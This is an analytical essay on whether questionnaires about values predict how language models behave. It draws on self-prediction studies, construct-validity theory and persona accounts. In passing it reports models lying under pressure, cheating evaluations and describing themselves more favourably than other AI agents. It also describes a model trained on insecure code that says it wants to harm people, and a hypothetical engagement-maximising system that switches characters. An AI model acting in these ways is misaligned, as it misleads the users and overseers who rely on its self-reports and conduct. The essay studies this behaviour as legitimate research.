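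Economic games allow a more detailed comparison because a choice in a game has measurable consequences for each player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers to separate questions and used those estimates to predict outcomes in the final round of several games. The final round is the simplest to interpret because no later moves can influence the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The size of the error for the partner's payoff and for the environment varied by game and model. A survey might therefore predict some of a model's priorities better than others.

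### Is the prediction about this model or about models in general?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models directly to predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations on subjects such as bias, cheating to get a good score, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested six small and medium-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

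In one evaluation, researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each subject in the MMLU knowledge test. The model then estimated these rates, and the researchers correlated its estimates with the measured rates. They also asked the model to estimate the same rates for "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the averages over all nine evaluations.

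| What the model saw before answering | Estimate for itself | Estimate for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| The exact questions from the evaluation | .24 | .28 |

Some of the lowest scores came from models that denied they would ever give in. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, estimated a 0% rate for every subject, which counts as a score of zero because a constant estimate can't show which subjects are riskier. Models scored higher when they saw the exact questions, but asking them about themselves worked no better than asking about AI agents in general.

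A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. Suppose a pupil lists the exam questions she expects to get wrong, and her list is fairly accurate. If her classmates' lists predict her mistakes just as well, she has shown that she knows which questions are hard, but not that she knows anything particular about herself. In the study, the average of the other models' estimates about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at .35, better than its own estimates did. The average of the other models' measured behaviour predicted it at .53, without asking the model anything.

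The result would mean less if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular to know about any one of them. Models did behave nearly alike on the knowledge test, where about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, but that share was as high as 97% on some of the evaluations with tools. Those evaluations are also the hardest to predict, since the model saw only the start of a long interaction. After the researchers accounted for how other models behave, a model's estimates based on the exact questions still added a little information, with a correlation of .12. This could reflect some self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the questions well.

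On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was about 15 percentage points when models saw only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so the result needs repeating, but it fits models' tendency to give socially desirable answers in questionnaires.

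A forecast of one's own behaviour differs from a value profile. People can be guided by their values and still predict poorly how often they will give in to pressure. The part of the study closest to a value survey described each choice as a conflict between values the model had stated. This predicted behaviour at only .09, but the researchers did not test a full questionnaire like the PVQ.

### Which favourable results have this control?

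Blandfort and Pawar list five works that found that measured values predict a model's behaviour in specific settings: separate studies by Chiu and colleagues, Slama and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues, as well as *Utility Engineering* and *AI Wellbeing* (2026). The last is a report on AI systems' "functional pleasure and pain" by Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety. Blandfort and Pawar argue that this research lacks a baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without consulting that model. The criticism affects the studies differently.

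As a control, Slama and colleagues had the models sort the entities alphabetically. This order barely correlated with the preferences (.06 to .09), so the preferences are not an arbitrary ordering habit. But the control doesn't test whether another model's preferences would predict the donation advice equally well. That seems possible, since *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes preferences as generally similar across models.

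The missing test needs no new data. Let $x$ be a model's own preference ranking, $y$ its donation advice and $z$ the average preference ranking of the other models. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ that remains after accounting for $z$ is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{xy}$ is .96, as for Model B, and the other two correlations are both .90. The partial correlation is then .79, so the model's own answers would add a great deal to the prediction. If the other two were both .98, the partial correlation would be about zero, and a survey of any other model would have predicted just as well. The published correlations of .94 to .98 are compatible with both cases.

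Hua and colleagues could run a similar check by predicting Grok-4's replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's value ranking. If accuracy fell well below the 88.1% achieved with Grok-4's own ranking, then Grok-4's ranking would contain information specific to that model. This criticism applies less to the HarmBench result of Chiu and colleagues, which compares models with each other, because a priority that all 28 models share equally can't explain why some have safer scores than others. That comparison lacks controls for the developer and the model's general capability.

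How much the control matters depends on what the prediction is for. If every model refuses more often to help with certain organisations, people who support those organisations will get less help whichever model they use, and surveying any one model could be enough to predict this. Someone choosing between two models needs to predict how their behaviour will differ, and none of these studies has yet shown that a value questionnaire can do that.

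## What could a model's answers be evidence of?

Suppose a survey ranks security first among a model's values, and the ranking holds when the researcher reverses the order of the options and draws more samples. The ranking could reflect how the model tends to act, but there are at least four other explanations. These explanations predict different results in further tests, so researchers can partly tell them apart.

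### What it takes to validate a measure

Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can check an anxiety score against anxiety itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to handle it. In one of its examples, students' test scores have a correlation of .50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test only has to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news. To separate the two, a researcher could check whether the scores also predict sweating when the students are threatened with losing money.

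A construct gets its meaning from a theory that links it to other constructs and to things we can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this theory a nomological network. Schwartz's circle is part of such a network for human values, since it predicts that people who value security tend to value conformity too. Researchers who survey models have mostly borrowed this network, although models' default answers often don't form the circle.

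When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. All three could explain why the models' PVQ-40 answers in Song and colleagues' study correlated so poorly with the replies to which the models assigned high probability. The questionnaire may not measure the models' priorities, those priorities may not affect this kind of reply, or the prepared replies may be too noisy to show the effect. We can't tell which from the low correlation alone.

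Cronbach and Meehl also show how to set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose benevolence scores correlate at .40 across models with a tendency to agree, which has nothing to do with benevolence. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (.40 squared) is irrelevant. If the scores also correlate at .60 with how helpfully the models act, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36% (.60 squared). The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

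*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computing. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. It counts a new arrest as a new crime, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. Another program that relied on arrests would probably give similar scores, and the agreement between the two programs would not reveal the fault they share. The agreement between the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 could mislead in the same way, because both use portraits whose topic is easy to recognise.

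### Five readings of one profile

A model's answers could be evidence of a **stable disposition**, such as a tendency to put security first in many situations, including ones unlike the survey. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and a model could similarly have this disposition because of how it would act, even without feelings or a self.

An experiment in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, somewhat supports this reading. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, a probability puzzle (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails), and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the model was generally more likely to write the outcome it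 preferred, while its base model was close to even. The model hadn't been asked for its preference and wasn't writing as the assistant. But an aversion to mass poisoning is weak evidence of how a model ranks benevolence and universalism.

A model's answers could be evidence of the traits of a character it plays. A model that learns to continue text learns to write in many voices. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, therefore describe a chatbot as playing a part set by the prompt and conversation. Marks and colleagues add that later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this reading, putting security first is a trait of the Assistant and need not be a trait of the model, just as a novelist can write a cautious character without being cautious.

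This idea explains some otherwise puzzling results. A model trained to write insecure code may also say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training may have led the model to play a malicious character. A character's traits can predict the model's behaviour very well for as long as the model plays that character.

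**Knowledge of what an assistant is supposed to say.** A job applicant who knows what the interviewer wants to hear may say they value teamwork. A model could similarly learn the approved answers, because developers reward some replies and discourage others. According to the post *LLMs roleplay characters*, a model is supposed to be truthful and friendly, and may be supposed to say that it has no feelings. It could answer a questionnaire according to these norms without following them elsewhere.

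Psychologists have told people either to "tell the truth" or to make themselves look good to an employer, to test whether they give flattering answers. If the scores change a lot between the two instructions, they are a poor guide to how the person typically behaves. Researchers could give models both instructions too, but identical profiles would be hard to interpret, because a model might give its most flattering answers even when told to tell the truth.

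**A general theory of AI assistants.** A model's training text contains a lot about chatbots, so it may answer a question about itself by working out what a typical assistant would do. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with tests of "empathy", in which a judge predicted how somebody else would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so they couldn't be evidence of insight into a particular person.

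Blandfort and Pawar found a comparable result when they gave models records of their own behaviour in some conditions and asked them to predict their behaviour in the others. The models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at .19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached .28. The models were also no better at using their own records than at using another model's.

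The pattern in a model's answers may be **a product of the instrument**, caused by the order of the options, their labels or the answer format. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences?*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently depending on whether they replied in free text or a fixed format. However, their ratings for two tasks in a row correlated with the sum of their ratings for each task separately, so the content of the tasks seems to have mattered too.

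### Which tests separate the readings?

The table shows what each reading predicts in its simplest form.

| Test | Disposition | Character | Supposed to say | Theory of assistants | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Choice may change |
| Reword the question | Same answer | Same answer | Same while the topic is obvious | Same answer | Answer may change |
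| Change the task | Mostly the same | Changes if the task calls up another character | Changes if other norms apply | Mostly the same | Changes if the format does |
| Disguise the value | Same answer | Same answer | Pattern weakens | Little change | Same bias |
| Ask about "AI agents in general" | Answer can differ | Answer can differ | Model describes itself more favourably | Same answer | Same bias |
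| Observe behaviour | Fits in many situations | Fits while the character lasts | Fits where training enforces the norm | Fits what models have in common | Doesn't fit |

Reversing the options can expose an order bias, but if a model passes this test, its answers could still fit any of the other four readings. They could even fit the instrument reading, if the bias comes from something other than order. Disguising which value a question is about tests whether the model is giving an approved answer to a topic it recognises. When Song and colleagues did this, the pattern weakened clearly for personality but only slightly for values.

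Asking a model about AI agents in general helps separate answers based on a theory of assistants from answers based on knowledge of what to say. If a model used only a general theory, it would describe itself and other agents in the same way. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for agents in general, which suggests that they combined a general theory with a flattering bias. When models had to choose which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, instead of stating how often they would do it, the average correlation with their actual behaviour rose from .04 to .22. One likely reason is that a model can't answer this kind of question by denying everything.

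To tell whether answers reflect the model's own disposition or the character it is playing, researchers have to change the character. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a study of Gemma 3 27B that used probes, small programs that read a quantity from a model's hidden states. Probes trained on the model's choices between tasks also tracked how its preferences changed when a system prompt gave it another persona. This fits the view that answers reflect the character, because the same internal signal seems to follow the preferences of whichever character is active. Altering that signal had a weak but statistically significant effect on the choices, so it plays some causal role in them.

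If a model always plays the same character, the two readings make the same predictions. The difference matters when a long conversation or an unusual prompt draws the model out of that character, because a survey of the Assistant may no longer apply.

Different answers in one profile can also have different explanations. A model might put benevolence first because that is the approved answer, and rank security above tradition only because security came first in the list. Cronbach and Meehl write that researchers validate the inferences drawn from a test, not the test itself. A profile might therefore support a prediction about the model's advice but not about its tool use.

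### Ascribing values because they predict

Philosophers disagree about whether predicting behaviour is enough to make the values in a profile real. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can guess correctly or incorrectly. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on how others interpret the person.

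In Dennett's intentional stance, we predict a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. We could instead predict it from its physics or design, but that is often impractical. The patterns we describe as beliefs and desires are still real enough to be useful. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that they "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

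For a value survey, this suggests asking whether ascribing values to a model predicts more of its behaviour than a simpler description does. DeepSeek V4 Flash at first answered "B" to nearly all the workplace dilemmas, so "it picks B" predicts those answers and ascribing values adds nothing. That rule fails for GPT-5.5, whose choices followed the content of the options, and a list of its priorities predicts them better. But such a list is not very useful if it predicts only the answers to more dilemmas of the same kind. Saying that a model values security would be much better justified if it also predicted the model's advice, refusals and actions with tools. Cronbach and Meehl likewise give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours.

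Someone who thinks values must be internal states would want more than accurate predictions, and would consider experiments that alter a model's hidden states important evidence. On the interpretive view, a researcher could ascribe values without knowing how the model produces its choices.

### A forced choice without a settled preference

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to show how a model can appear to have made up its mind. In the game, one player thinks of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it and then reveals it. A chatbot can play this role without choosing an object in advance, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its answers.

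A survey could produce the same effect. Suppose a model has no preference between security and hedonism, but picks one at random at the start of each conversation and favours it in all ten answers. Each conversation shows a firm preference, although half favour security and half hedonism. Treating the conversations as respondents would give a Cronbach's alpha of 1, because the answers to all ten questions change together. Asking each question in a new conversation would reveal the even split.

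Shanahan and colleagues, writing about base models in 2023, note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in hidden text. Current models that reason before answering can do this. Writing down a choice makes it stable within a conversation, but the model might choose differently in the next one. Training a model to play one Assistant could also make some preferences consistent across conversations, especially those its developer cares about.

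Chetvergov and colleagues found that models' hidden states encoded a choice more clearly after the model had made it than at the end of the prompt. This fits the idea that a model forms its preference while answering, but the evidence is weak, because any answer leaves a trace in the hidden states, even if the preference existed beforehand.

For some pairs of values, there may be no fact about which one a model values more. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a file from the computer scientist John McCarthy's directory, argues that concepts such as belief are "meaningful only in approximate theories". It may be roughly true that a model values honesty more than power, while there is no fact about whether it values creativity more than adaptability. A forced-choice survey would still rank both pairs, though it would be more accurate to report creativity and adaptability as unordered.

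### Values that depend on context

A model's priorities could depend on context, just as a nurse may put safety first at work and excitement first on holiday. Trhlik and colleagues describe the preferences they measured across writing tasks as "a context-indexed family of stances".

Scores can change even when a measurement is reliable. Jacobs and Wallach point out that most people get shorter as they age, so an accurate ruler will give different results many years apart. To check whether a model's priorities depend on context, researchers can repeat the survey with several wordings in each context. If they do, the profiles should differ clearly more between contexts than between wordings in the same context.

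"It depends on context" can be used to excuse any inconsistency after the fact. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to change a theory that has failed, but require them to test the new version on fresh data. Someone who thinks a model values security more in formal writing should therefore predict its profile for a new formal task, such as a legal letter, before collecting the answers. The character reading might lead to the same prediction, if formal tasks elicit a more cautious character. Varying the persona with the task fixed, and then the task with the persona fixed, would help to separate the two explanations.

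### Missing values and consistent answers

A survey can fail to detect a value that a model has. The model may not give a valid answer, as happened with most of the base models in Chetvergov and colleagues' study. A position lock can hide a preference, and a questionnaire can't detect a value that none of its items cover.

Marks and colleagues use a thought experiment to describe a more unusual possibility. A developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. None of these characters has to value engagement, so surveying each one might not reveal that the system as a whole pursues it. A survey of the Assistant might therefore miss something that affects how the whole system behaves.

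Consistent answers don't show that a model holds a value either. A model can answer consistently because it recognises the topic, remembers its earlier answers or follows a simple rule. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high consistency within a test can make it less valid. If a theory predicts that a trait will vary between situations, scores that never change count against the test. For a model whose values depend on context, an identical profile in every task would be a reason to doubt the survey.

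*Do LLMs Have Desires?* distinguishes a preference that a model reports from a desire that motivates it. The models didn't produce better work when doing so could bring about an outcome they preferred. The quality of their work did change when the researchers urged them to try harder, gave them a role to play or included signs that the task was harmful. This shows that the measure could detect changes in quality, which makes the lack of an effect from preferences more convincing. But a developer might have trained the models to work equally well whoever benefits. In that case, the result would show that their preferences don't affect their effort, but those preferences could still affect something else, such as the advice the models give.
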